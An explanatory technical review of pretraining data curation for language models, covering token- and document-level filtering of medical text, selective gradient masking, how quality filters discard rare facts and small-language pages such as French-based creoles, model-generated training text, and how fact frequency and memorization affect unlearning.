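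To label individual tokens, the researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that separates a language model's internal activity into features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. They found 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. Running this on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they trained a 224-million-parameter classifier on the labels. The classifier reads the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" could refer to medicine or to computer security depending on its context.

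Rathi and Radford used the labels in two ways. In *loss masking*, the model gets the medical tokens as input but isn't trained to predict them. *Removal* also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so they never reach the model. Loss masking keeps sentences intact, but the model may learn something about medical words from having them in its input.

### Calculating a compute slowdown

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the effect of filtering as a *compute slowdown*. They first measured a filtered model's loss on medical text. From a curve of loss against computing power for unfiltered models, they then read how much compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss. The slowdown is the ratio

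$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{\text{compute used to train the filtered model}}{\text{compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss}}.$$

For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30 times with document filtering and more than 7,000 times with token removal. An unfiltered model could therefore match the token-removal model's loss on medical text with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

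Such ratios can sound more dramatic than the difference in loss. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power $-\alpha$, then

$$\text{slowdown} = \left(\frac{L_{\text{filtered}}}{L_{\text{unfiltered}}}\right)^{1/\alpha},$$

where both models used the same amount of compute. With an illustrative $\alpha$ of 0.05, a 30-fold slowdown corresponds to a loss 19% higher, and a 7,000-fold slowdown to a loss 56% higher. The 7,000-fold figure may also involve some extrapolation. The 1.8-billion-parameter model used only about 890 times as much compute as the 61-million-parameter one, so the matching unfiltered model would be smaller than any in that range.

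Loss may also exaggerate the effect of token filtering, because the model was not trained to predict medical words, even if it has learned about them. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested the largest models on exam questions. The filtered models scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. When asked how adults get botulism, a form of food poisoning, the model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

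### The cost to biology

Filtering out medical text also removes some knowledge of biology. Rathi and Radford filtered different amounts of text, from 3% to 50% of all tokens, from the training data of 521-million-parameter models. At the same loss on medical text, token filtering harmed knowledge of biology less than document filtering did. In the 1.8-billion-parameter models, token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions but not on questions about other sciences or the humanities.

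*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), a later replication, found less difference in selectivity between document and token filtering. It used a similar medical filter on models with up to about 1 billion parameters. For the largest model, document filtering raised the loss on correct answers to medical questions by 1.27 and to biology questions by 0.44. Token filtering raised these losses by 3.04 and 1.01. With both methods, the increase for biology was about a third of the increase for medicine, so on this test token filtering was more thorough but not clearly more selective.

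### Noisy labels and lower thresholds

Rathi and Radford tested how much labelling errors matter by flipping some of their classifier's labels at random and training models with up to 521 million parameters. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective when there were few to begin with, but further errors made little difference once there were many. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens, so even the 7,000-fold slowdown came from an imperfect filter.

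Developers can partly compensate for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold so that it removes more text. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, this brought large enough models closer to the goal of high loss on medicine and low loss on everything else, though it also worsened performance on other subjects. Rathi and Radford explain that an aggressive filter removes nearly all the medical text but leaves some text about everything else, from which a larger model can learn enough. However, larger models' ability to learn from less text could also help them learn from any medical text that remains.

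Token classifiers also learned better from poor training labels than document classifiers did. Rathi and Radford used a weak classifier to label training data for a stronger one. The stronger classifier outperformed the weak one when both labelled tokens, but not when both labelled documents.

A filter also has to work from the start of training. When Rathi and Radford started filtering 40% of the way through training, the filter was about ten times less effective than when they used it throughout. Later training on filtered text therefore didn't fully erase what the models had learned from the early medical text.

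### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Developers can try to control where the model stores what it learns from target documents, instead of trying to find every one. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) do this with *selective gradient masking*, which reserves a small part of the network for the domain to be forgotten and sets those parameters to zero after training.

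When a training example is labelled as target material, the whole network processes it, but only the reserved parameters change. When an example is confidently labelled as harmless, the software switches off the reserved parameters, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Examples with no confident label can change every parameter. The hope is that the reserved parameters specialise in the target domain early, so that later target examples mostly change those parameters even without a label.

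Shilov and colleagues first tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. In each layer of their 64-million-parameter model, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 feed-forward units. They then left some of the Spanish text unlabelled, as if a classifier had missed it.

When even a little Spanish text remained in the training data, loss on Spanish fell quickly with ordinary filtering and more slowly with selective gradient masking. When 1% of the Spanish text (about 7 million tokens) was unlabelled, the masked model ended up almost as bad at Spanish as a model that had seen none. However, the masked model learned English more slowly. Its final loss on English was about the same as a model trained with a 99% complete filter had reached 80% of the way through training.

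Shilov and colleagues measured how much Spanish the rest of the network learned by comparing the masked model with ordinary models trained on all the English text plus varying amounts of Spanish. When 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled, the masked model did as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The ratio of these two amounts, called *leakage*, is 0.7%. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

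These experiments are a favourable test because Spanish made up more than half of the corpus and has a distinctive vocabulary. Shilov and colleagues also trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia, where articles labelled as biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. They compared selective gradient masking with a weak filter, which removed those articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to match each result.

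| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95–96% | 95–96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

A 99% reduction is a 100-fold slowdown, and a 95–96% reduction is a 20- to 25-fold slowdown. Selective gradient masking therefore removed more biology than the strict filter, and it preserved more of the related subjects. Its effect on general knowledge was equivalent to losing about 5% of the training compute, while the filtered models did better than the unfiltered one because they trained on more general text in place of what was removed. The tests measured only loss, not what the models could do.

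The approach also helps with rarer subjects. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added a small removable module to each layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each subject made up about 0.25% of the training data of an 800-million-parameter model. When half of the data had no labels, a filtered model had the same loss on these subjects as an unfiltered model 85% of the way through training. Their model, with the modules removed, only matched the unfiltered model at 60% of the way through.

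A filter that misses half of the target documents may therefore achieve little. But these percentages can't be compared directly with Rathi and Radford's slowdowns. Roland and colleagues compared each model with earlier stages of one unfiltered model's training, whereas Rathi and Radford compared theirs with separate, smaller models.

### Do larger models need more complete filters?

Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew to 1.8 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues found the same up to 5 billion. They suggest that small models improve on a specialist subject mostly by learning general features of language, which they can still learn from the filtered data. Larger models have already learned these features, so more of their improvement depends on specialist text.

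Yet larger models also learn from fewer examples, so *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists whether they will need more extensive filtering as unclear. Shilov and colleagues argue that they will, because Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a behaviour at every model size they tested. If the corpus grows tenfold and recall stays at 95%, the filter in the earlier example would miss 500,000 documents instead of 50,000. Missing only 250 of the original million would require 99.975% recall. But the documents Souly and colleagues used all taught one simple association, and learning a whole subject probably takes many more.

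These findings can be reconciled, because "more effective" only means that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grows, and the documents a filter misses can become more important at the same time. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured this by removing varying proportions of the training signal for particular skills. Their main example was getting out of check in chess. The models still read every move, but the training loss left out some or all of their predictions when the player was in check.

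Let $f$ be the fraction of the skill's examples that remain in training. Let $\tau$ be what the rest of the corpus teaches about the skill, relative to what the skill's own examples add. For a fully trained model and a partly trained one that do equally well on other text, the odds of a legal escape are related by

$$\text{odds}(f) = \text{odds}(1)\times\frac{f+\tau}{1+\tau}.$$

As the chess models got better at predicting other moves, $\tau$ fell from about 0.15 to about 0.015. Fully trained models improved at escaping check much faster than models that trained only on other positions. Putting both values into the formula gives these odds as a fraction of a fully trained model's:

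| Examples left in training | Less advanced model ($\tau$ = 0.15) | More advanced model ($\tau$ = 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.217 | 0.113 |
| 5% | 0.174 | 0.064 |
| 1% | 0.139 | 0.025 |
| None | 0.130 | 0.015 |

Removing 95% of the examples has a larger effect on the more advanced model, which fits the finding that filtering becomes more effective with scale. But the last 5% also matter more for that model. Removing them too lowers its relative odds by about three-quarters, compared with about a quarter for the less advanced model.

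The formula predicted the chess results closely without any fitted parameters. It also worked fairly well for 7-billion-parameter models learning countries' capitals, but only after fitting for several other skills. It describes the share of examples left after filtering, so it doesn't settle whether a fixed number of missed documents would become enough in a larger corpus.

Even a perfect filter can leave a model with part of a skill. Marosi and Antal trained other chess models only on games without a check. When these models faced a check for the first time, their highest-ranked legal reply matched the move played in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models trained on ordinary games. The models had learned to choose well among legal replies, even though they hadn't fully learned which replies were legal.

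How widely the target material is spread also affects how complete a filter must be. If a fraction $p$ of documents contain target material, a filter has recall $r$, and the developer replaces removed documents with others that have passed through the same filter, the target's remaining share relative to its original share is

$$\frac{1-r}{1-pr}.$$

For a rare subject, this is almost exactly $1-r$, so 95% recall leaves about 5% of the original share. But about 94% of the chess games contained a check. At that rate, 95% recall would leave nearly half of the original share, and leaving only 10% of it would take about 99.4% recall. Filtering by document may therefore be impractical for a capability that draws on material in most documents.

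The most direct test of a nearly complete filter on a larger language model used the programming language Rust. Marosi and Antal trained a 7-billion-parameter model on data in which Rust had 3% of its usual share, leaving about 259,000 Rust tokens. The model predicted Rust-specific terms with 52% accuracy, versus 76% for an unfiltered model, and 18% of its answers to a set of programming tasks compiled, versus 45%. Removing 97% of the Rust data therefore weakened the skill substantially but didn't eliminate it. The model was trained on about 4 billion tokens, far fewer than usual for its size, so the result may not hold for a fully trained model.

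Fine-tuning experiments also suggest that models can learn from small amounts of target text. In Glarou and Jaggi's medical experiments, a filtered model with about 1 billion parameters matched an unfiltered model's loss on text from PubMed, a collection of medical papers, after fine-tuning on only about 100,000 tokens of it. If the 50,000 missed documents in the earlier example averaged 1,000 tokens, they would contain 500 times as much text. But missed documents are scattered throughout training, whereas fine-tuning presents the text all at once at the end. Some of the drop in loss may also come from learning the style of medical papers rather than their content.

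Results differ on whether larger filtered models are easier to restore. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more, which could contribute to the difference.

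Rathi and Radford warn that the trend towards more effective filtering could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses, or from examples in its prompt. They call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

### What to measure at frontier scale

The most useful experiment would vary both filter recall and model size. Researchers could train models of several sizes with 90%, 99%, 99.9% and 100% of the target documents removed, then measure each model's ability. If larger models stayed below a fixed level of ability with 99% recall, the missed documents would be tolerable at those sizes. If they exceeded that level but models of the same size trained with perfect filters did not, the missed documents would be responsible. If both groups exceeded it, the models would be learning the skill from the rest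 of the corpus, and a more complete filter wouldn't help.

These experiments would also need to separate the effect of the number of missed documents from the effect of their share of the corpus. One set of runs could keep the number fixed as the corpus grows, and another could keep the share fixed. Both sets should include models trained on hundreds of tokens per parameter, because many current models are trained that way and most of the experiments discussed here used about 20 or fewer. The missed documents should also come from real classifiers, since random errors can't show what happens when a filter misses an entire subtopic.

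Training many frontier models just for this would be very expensive. A developer could instead invent several harmless technical subjects and add a different number of documents about each to a single large training run. Tests on those subjects would show roughly how many documents a model of that size needs to learn facts and procedures it can't learn from the rest of the corpus. To estimate how much a real dangerous skill depends on other text, the developer would still need at least one matched pair of filtered and unfiltered models.

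## What does ordinary quality filtering take out of the tail?

Most filtering is meant to remove spam, boilerplate and gibberish, not material on dangerous subjects. Developers discard most of every web crawl this way. They judge pages mainly by language, layout and style, so they can lose a rare fact because its page is badly formatted.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, built a widely used English corpus called DCLM-Baseline from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They started with 240 trillion tokens and kept 3.8 trillion, or 1.6%. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied the same filters to a small random sample of that pool and measured how much text was left:

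| Filter | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| English pages only | 28.2% |
| No pages with heavy repetition | 45.3% |
| Only pages with common English words | 50.4% |
| These and similar rules together | 13% |
| All rules, deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

In the first three rows, the researchers applied a single rule to the raw text.

### Where each step loses rare text

The pipeline first identifies each page's language. If the software has no label for that language, the pipeline discards the page or files it under another language. A commonly used program covers 176 languages, and a newer one, GlotLID, covers 1,880. The software also gives each label a confidence score, and developers often discard pages that score below a single cut-off for all languages. That penalises languages with a close relative, because the software rarely gives a high score to either of the two. In *FineWeb2*,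 Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) trained models on text selected at different cut-offs. The best cut-offs were above 0.8 for Arabic and Russian but about 0.3 for Swahili, and even that removed almost 65% of the pages labelled as Swahili.

Rules then remove pages with unusual statistics. One rule requires at least two occurrences of words such as "the", "of" and "with", which a table of measurements may not contain. Another removes pages on which too few words contain letters. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *CuraWeb* that this rule discards mathematics and science pages full of formulas. They relaxed or dropped eight rules and let pages on mathematics, science and code skip this stage. Their version kept 34.2 billion of 39.1 billion English pages, while the standard rules kept 12.7 billion. Many of the extra pages were poor, and a later filter removed about a third of what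 the relaxed rules had let through.

Deduplication keeps one page from each group of near-identical ones. This can help the tail, since it reduces a news story copied a thousand times to one page and keeps a unique page. But pages can look alike and still contain different facts. Li, Zhou and colleagues examined pairs of pages with similarity scores of 0.95 to 0.96 from an embedding model, which represents meaning as a list of numbers. GPT-4o classified 54.5% of these pairs as non-duplicates. Specialist pages are especially likely to be mistaken for duplicates because they share so much terminology. The researchers reduced such errors by requiring several matches before removing a page. They still count tax calculators for different places as redundant, although each may contain a rate found on few other pages.

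The quality classifier removes the most text. Li, Fang and colleagues trained a simple program to tell good examples from bad ones using words and pairs of adjacent words. The good examples were instructions with model answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The bad examples were random web pages. They kept the 10% of pages that scored highest. A page passes if its wording resembles a helpful explanation, so a ship's register could state hundreds of rare facts and still fail. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that this kind of classifier favours the good examples that differ most from ordinary web text. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) cites evidence that it may also remove good writing in dialect or colloquial language.

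The classifier doesn't necessarily remove whole subjects. Li, Zhou and colleagues sorted pages into 26 broad topics and measured how evenly each corpus covered them. Common Crawl was as varied as a corpus split equally among about 22 topics. The equivalent number was about 20 for DCLM-Baseline and about 13 for FineWeb-Edu, which selects for educational value. Categories this broad can't show whether a filter removed obscure details within each topic.

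Finally, developers repeat or add text from sources they favour, such as Wikipedia. This increases exposure to the facts in those sources and reduces the share of all other text. Penedo and colleagues instead based the number of repeats on how many near-copies a page had before deduplication. They repeated pages less in groups where their filtering rules rejected more pages. In French, some duplicated pages appeared up to ten times in the final corpus, while pages that had no near-copies appeared once. In most languages they checked, these unique pages were of below-average quality, as measured by the rejection rate.

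### Creole pages in the discard pile

The clearest evidence of loss comes from small languages. In *KréyoLID*, Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2025) examined pages that the FineWeb2 pipeline had labelled as French-based creoles and then discarded. They counted a page as usable if it contained at least five different words from a list of words distinctive to the language.

| Creole | Usable pages kept | Usable pages discarded | All pages discarded |
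|---|---|---|---|
| Lesser Antillean | 900 | 7,400 | 109,000 |
| French Guianese | 900 | 1,800 | 5,600 |
| Haitian | 222,800 | 351,000 | 4,466,700 |
| Mauritian | 7,800 | 6,900 | 807,000 |
| Réunionese | 7,400 | 3,500 | 7,800 |

For Lesser Antillean Creole, the pipeline discarded about eight usable pages for every one it kept. Restoring them would make the corpus about nine times as large. (The paper's text says that the discarded pages alone outnumber the kept ones by more than nine to one, but its own counts give eight.)

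The filter mostly removed the right pages, since only 7% of the discarded Lesser Antillean pages passed the word test. It was less reliable in what it kept, as only 38% of the roughly 20,000 pages in the final Mauritian corpus passed. Most of the raw text appeared to be noise, much of it from commercial websites. The word test also makes mistakes. Dent and colleagues read some of the recovered pages and found that most were in the right creole or a close relative, but a few were in other languages. On a separate set of Wikipedia articles, the test missed about a fifth of those in French Guianese Creole.

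The text that survives filtering can also be narrow in content. FineWeb2 covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, but only 474 have more than 1,000 documents. In 70% of the combinations, more than half of the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites. This is partly because little else is online in many of these languages, and partly because the software that identifies languages was often trained on Bible translations. A model trained on such a corpus may learn a language's grammar but few of the facts its speakers write about.

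Developers are also adapting quality classifiers to other languages. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), a French model scored 42.09% when researchers kept the top 15% of pages and 40.64% with the usual 10%. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) found that classifiers derived from English ones work about as well as native multilingual ones, but the scores they assign shift for languages outside their training data. A fixed cut-off could therefore remove too much of one language and too little of another.

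### Questions taken from rejected pages

In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) used the DCLM classifier in reverse, taking the low-scoring part of a public web corpus and searching it for pages that disagreed about a fact. For example, one page gives Mother Teresa's birthday as 26 August 1910 and another as 27 August. They turned these disagreements into ElephantBench, a test of 1,094 questions. A model achieves *complete recall* on a question if it gives both accounts and no wrong answer, without looking anything up.

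The six open-weight models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged 5.48% complete recall. The best model with more than a trillion parameters, Kimi K3, reached 52.38%.

These figures don't measure the share of rare facts that models know, because a model that gives only one of the two accounts also falls short. Kimi K3 usually fell short this way, and it gave at least one accepted answer, with no wrong ones, to about 98% of the questions. Smaller models often knew neither account, and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model failed completely on 57% of the questions.

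ElephantBench also doesn't show that filtering removed these facts from any model's training data. Pan and colleagues kept a question only if they could confirm both answers in authoritative sources such as Wikipedia, which developers usually include in training data. They didn't know what most of the models had trained on. One of two conflicting dates may also be an error, in which case filtering should remove it.

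The test does link recall of the less common account to how often it appears. Pan and colleagues counted the pages supporting each account in their low-scoring corpus. One standard deviation more support for the less common account went with 15 percentage points more complete recall. If less common accounts appear mainly on low-scoring pages, filtering out those pages would make models more one-sided. Testing that would require training one model with those pages and another without them.

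### Why developers filter anyway

Models trained on filtered text score better on benchmarks for the same computing power. Li, Fang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from DCLM-Baseline. It did about as well as Llama 3 8B on an average of 53 tests and took 6.6 times less compute to train. Stricter filtering also raised scores. Models trained on the top 20%, 15% and 10% of pages scored 38.7, 39.8 and 41.0, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 models did better on eight tasks when trained on 172 billion filtered tokens than when trained on a random selection.

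Few of these tests cover obscure facts, but filtering may help with some of those too. A run of 2.6 trillion tokens covers only about 1% of a 240-trillion-token pool, so a page about a minor poet would have about a 1% chance of inclusion if a developer chose the text at random. Drawing the same amount from DCLM-Baseline would raise that chance to about 68% for a page that passed the filter and cut it to zero for one that didn't. At a fixed token budget, filtering therefore favours rare facts that someone has explained in clear English over those that appear only in lists, forum posts or other languages.

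Filtering may also leave more room for the facts that remain, since filler can crowd out useful facts, as Allen-Zhu and Li found.

### When an unfiltered corpus does better

Mohri and colleagues asked what happens when computing power is no longer the limit. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made the five filtered versions listed in the first table. They trained models of different sizes on each version for up to about 100 billion tokens, repeating the text many times. They compared the models by their average loss on three other collections of text. Each collection was either filtered or written by a model, so the comparison didn't favour models that had learned to predict junk.

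At 15 million parameters, models trained on the unfiltered text never did as well as those trained on text from the four looser filters. From 330 million parameters upwards, models trained on the unfiltered text did better than those trained on text from any of the five filters, after enough training. The DCLM filter left only about 14 million tokens, so the larger models trained on its output might have done worse only because they ran out of text. Mohri and colleagues repeated the test with 100 million DCLM tokens, and the unfiltered text still gave better results.

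The amount of training needed for unfiltered text to beat filtered text rose steeply with the size of the pool. A 1-billion-parameter model did better with unfiltered text than with text filtered by the RefinedWeb rules (the fourth row of the first table) after about one pass over 670 million unfiltered tokens, three passes over 2 billion, or ten over 10 billion. An 80-million-parameter model never did better with unfiltered text on the largest pool.

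Extrapolating to all 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that the unfiltered pool would win at about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. They put the largest current training runs at about $5\times10^{26}$, or 2,000 times less. Training compute is roughly six operations per parameter per token, so with four passes over the pool, the model would have

$$\frac{10^{30}}{6 \times 4 \times 2.4\times10^{14}} \approx 1.7\times10^{14}$$

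parameters. That is about 170 trillion, or roughly 100 times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro. The extrapolation also covers only the RefinedWeb rules, not the DCLM classifier, and only dense models.

For a large English corpus, filtering still makes sense at current budgets. The case is weaker for a small corpus, which a developer has enough compute to repeat many times. Many languages have only small corpora, so loose filtering might suit them best, although Mohri and colleagues didn't test this.

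To test how much bad text a model can tolerate, Mohri and colleagues also added pages with their words in random order. A 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with these pages than without them, except when there was eight times as much shuffled text as original text. That run was still improving when it ended. Shuffling destroys the grammar but leaves "France" and "Paris" on the same page. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough model handles bad text with components that don't disturb what it has learned from good text. Huang and colleagues give a similar explanation for how wide networks retain rare tasks.

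False statements are a different problem. When Mohri and colleagues had a language model check web pages that matched test questions in four subjects, pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one. That ratio protects well-documented facts, but if only one page states a fact correctly, a single wrong page is enough to cancel it out.

None of this directly measures recall of rare facts, and Lu and Zhang found that average loss is a poor guide to it. The unfiltered pool contains facts that the filtered versions lack, but we don't know whether the models learned them.

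### Recovering useful pages

Some developers keep their filters but search the rejected text for pages worth keeping. In *Unlocking Latent Value*, Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026) sorted a web corpus at Amazon into 200 quality levels. Developers would normally train mainly on the top level. The researchers also kept about 10% of the text from levels 191 to 199, selecting only pages that assumed some education, involved several steps of reasoning and would not go out of date.

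Models trained on the recovered text had 10.9% lower loss on the answers to a set of mathematics problems than models trained on the top level, and 13.7% lower loss on programming problems. Even models trained on text from levels 150 to 190, which developers often discard, did better on programming than those trained on the top level, after the same filtering. On MMLU, the test of academic subjects, models trained on the recovered text did slightly worse than those trained on the top level.

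That pattern suggests that the method recovers more material for general skills than for rare facts. Requiring pages to stay up to date removes most news, where many one-off facts appear. Varshney and colleagues also found that looser filters preserved broad knowledge better than strict ones. They suggest using loose filters early in training and strict ones later.

The corpus that Li, Zhou and colleagues built with relaxed rules improved scores on knowledge tests. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens of it scored 47.2% on MMLU, compared with 39.2% for one trained on DCLM-Baseline. But they had also changed the deduplication and favoured informative pages when sampling. In a separate comparison, their filtering kept about twice as much good text as a purely rule-based version, but scores were about the same, so the gain can't be credited to the recovered pages alone.

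For small languages, a targeted search may work better than a general filter. Dent and colleagues used their word lists to search 2.6 billion web pages in two to four and a half hours, at least 50 times faster than a comparable pipeline. They found several hundred reliable documents for each of the two creoles they examined most closely, even with a strict cut-off.

### Text written by models

Developers can also have a language model rewrite rejected pages or produce new text. Generated text tends to contain fewer rare things than the text the model learned from, partly because of how software picks each token. *Top-k* sampling picks from only the $k$ most probable tokens, and *top-p* sampling from only the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. As Badhe and colleagues point out, the correct token for a rare fact often falls outside that set. Suppose a model gives three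 well-known towns probabilities of 50%, 30% and 12% as a poet's birthplace, and the correct village 5%. With $p$ set to 0.9, the software picks from only the three towns, so it never names the village.

Repeatedly training models on generated text loses more rare facts, even without a cut-off. Suppose each new model trains only on text from the previous one and, on average, reproduces each fact as often as it appeared in that text. A fact expected to appear once in the generated text has a 37% chance ($e^{-1}$) of not appearing, and then no later model can learn it. The chance that it has disappeared rises to 73% after five rounds. A fact expected to appear 100 times is almost certain to remain after five rounds.

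Researchers named this kind of decline *model collapse* after seeing it in early experiments where each model learned mostly or entirely from its predecessor's output. Rare content disappeared first. Later experiments added generated text to the original human text instead of replacing it, which largely prevented the runaway decline. In the example above, the original page about the poet would stay in the corpus every round, but its share would shrink as generated text accumulated, and a small model might then fail to learn from it.

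Rewriting a page carries less risk than generating text from memory, because the model works from the source page and loses only the details it omits or changes. Model-written pages are also entering web crawls without any developer choosing them. The pool sampled by Mohri and colleagues predates 2023, so it probably contains few such pages. Mohri and colleagues expect the proportion to grow in later crawls and say it is unclear whether this will do harm.

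## Is rare knowledge easier or harder to unlearn?

Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a trained model. Making a model stop recalling a fact seems easier when the fact appears rarely in the training data. But if the aim is to match a model that never trained on certain examples, rare examples that the model has memorized can be the hardest to unlearn.

### How unlearning works

Most unlearning methods train the model further on two sets of examples. The *forget set* contains what the developer wants to remove, and the *retain set* represents what the model should keep. The training software minimizes

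$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}},$$

where each term is an average over its set and $\alpha$ controls how strongly the training protects other knowledge. The retain loss is often the ordinary next-token loss, and the methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

In *gradient ascent*, the forget loss is the next-token loss with its sign reversed, so each update makes the model worse at predicting the forget set. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, the forget loss is about −0.1. Pushing that probability down to 0.01 lowers the loss to about −4.6, and the loss has no lower limit. It also doesn't specify what the model should answer instead, and too many steps can ruin the model's other abilities.

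*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) changes the model's internal activity instead. It trains the model so that text about the unwanted subject produces activity close to a random direction, which leaves later layers little useful information. Text from the retain set should produce the same activity as before.

### Frequent facts are harder to remove

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, tested how frequency affects unlearning. They trained GPT-2 models with 20 million to 210 million parameters from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, showing the biographies of one group of people ten times as often as the rest. They then made the models unlearn answers to questions about either that group or an equally large group whose biographies were shown less often.

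When the researchers asked questions, both groups seemed equally well forgotten. In the 20-million-parameter model, accuracy on questions about people's employers fell below 20% for each group. But when the researchers gave the model the start of a biography and had it fill in the employer, it kept about 20 percentage points more accuracy for the frequent group. The gap between the two tests was wider in larger models, because unlearning suppressed their answers but left more of the biographical information intact.

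Results were similar with SimNPO, a gentler method that pushes less hard on answers that are already improbable. The exception was training the models to reply "I don't know". They learned to do so, but could still complete at least 98% of the biographies in both groups.

Krishnan and colleagues then unlearned real facts from OLMo-7B, whose pretraining data is public. They measured a fact's frequency by counting how often its subject and answer appeared within 200 tokens of each other.

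| Type of fact | Median count, infrequent group | Median count, frequent group |
|---|---|---|
| Countries' capitals | 4,897 | 1,749,344 |
| Authors of books | 124 | 21,362 |
| Mixed facts from Wikipedia | 226 | 185,913 |

When unlearning harmed other abilities by a similar amount, the model forgot the infrequent facts more thoroughly than the frequent ones. Accuracy on reworded questions sometimes fell for the frequent facts too, but the model still scored above 99% on them when it was shown a question with its correct answer and asked whether the answer was true. This check used only correct answers, so a model that had become inclined to answer "true" would also pass. Still, the same model scored lower on the infrequent facts.

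The biographies provide cleaner evidence because the researchers assigned people's details at random and frequency was the main difference between the groups, whereas a famous capital also has more connections to other facts the model has learned. Even the less common biographies appeared at least 100 times in training, and every book in the infrequent group appeared near its author's name more than 100 times, so the experiments don't test facts that appear only once or twice in training.

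The effect of model size is less settled than the effect of frequency. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that larger models had memorized more before unlearning, but that measures of forgetting ended up in a similar range at every size. The main difference was that larger models kept more of their other abilities. Most unlearning experiments use models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, according to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025). The survey also cites evidence that storing an unlearned model's parameters at lower precision can bring back removed knowledge.

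### Memorized images are harder to unlearn

Studies of image classifiers seem to show the opposite. In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) ranked training images by memorization score, which measures how much more likely a model is to classify an image correctly if it trained on that image. They then tried to make a model unlearn the 3,000 images with the highest scores, the 3,000 with the lowest, or 3,000 from the middle.

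They judged each result against a model retrained without the chosen images, using the score

$$(1-\Delta_{\text{forget}})(1-\Delta_{\text{retain}})(1-\Delta_{\text{test}}),$$

where each $\Delta$ is the difference in accuracy between the unlearned and the retrained model on one set of images. A perfect match scores 1. Most methods did worst on the most memorized images.

This follows partly from the definition of the memorization score. The original and retrained models mostly agree on images with low scores, so doing nothing counts as successful unlearning. They disagree on highly memorized images, so an unlearning method has to change the model's answers.

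Methods that train the model on deliberately wrong labels showed the reverse trend. They sharply reduced accuracy on all the images. This brought the model closer to the retrained model on memorized images but made it too inaccurate on ordinary ones. Zhao and colleagues used this difference to unlearn a mixed set of images in stages. They left the least memorized images alone, trained further on the retained images to weaken the middle group, and relabelled the most memorized. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this scored 0.965, compared with 0.849 for the best single method they tested on the whole set at once.

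Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, ran similar tests using Feldman and Zhang's published memorization scores. They mainly studied an optimizer that seeks parameters where small changes hardly affect the loss. With ordinary training instead of this optimizer, a method combining gradient ascent with training on retained images scored 78.8 out of 100 on the most memorized ImageNet images and 88.5 on the least memorized. Tang and Khanna suggest that models learn atypical examples later and after more updates, so removing them also takes more steps, which can damage other knowledge.

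The pattern didn't hold for every method. One method trained the model to imitate the original model on retained images and depart from it on the images to be forgotten. On CIFAR-100, it scored 58.4 for the most memorized images but only 12.7 for the least memorized.

### How both results can be true

A fact's frequency and a page's memorization score measure different things. The score is near zero if many other pages state the same fact, and high if the model learned the fact from that page alone. The model may also never have learned a rare fact, in which case there is nothing to unlearn.

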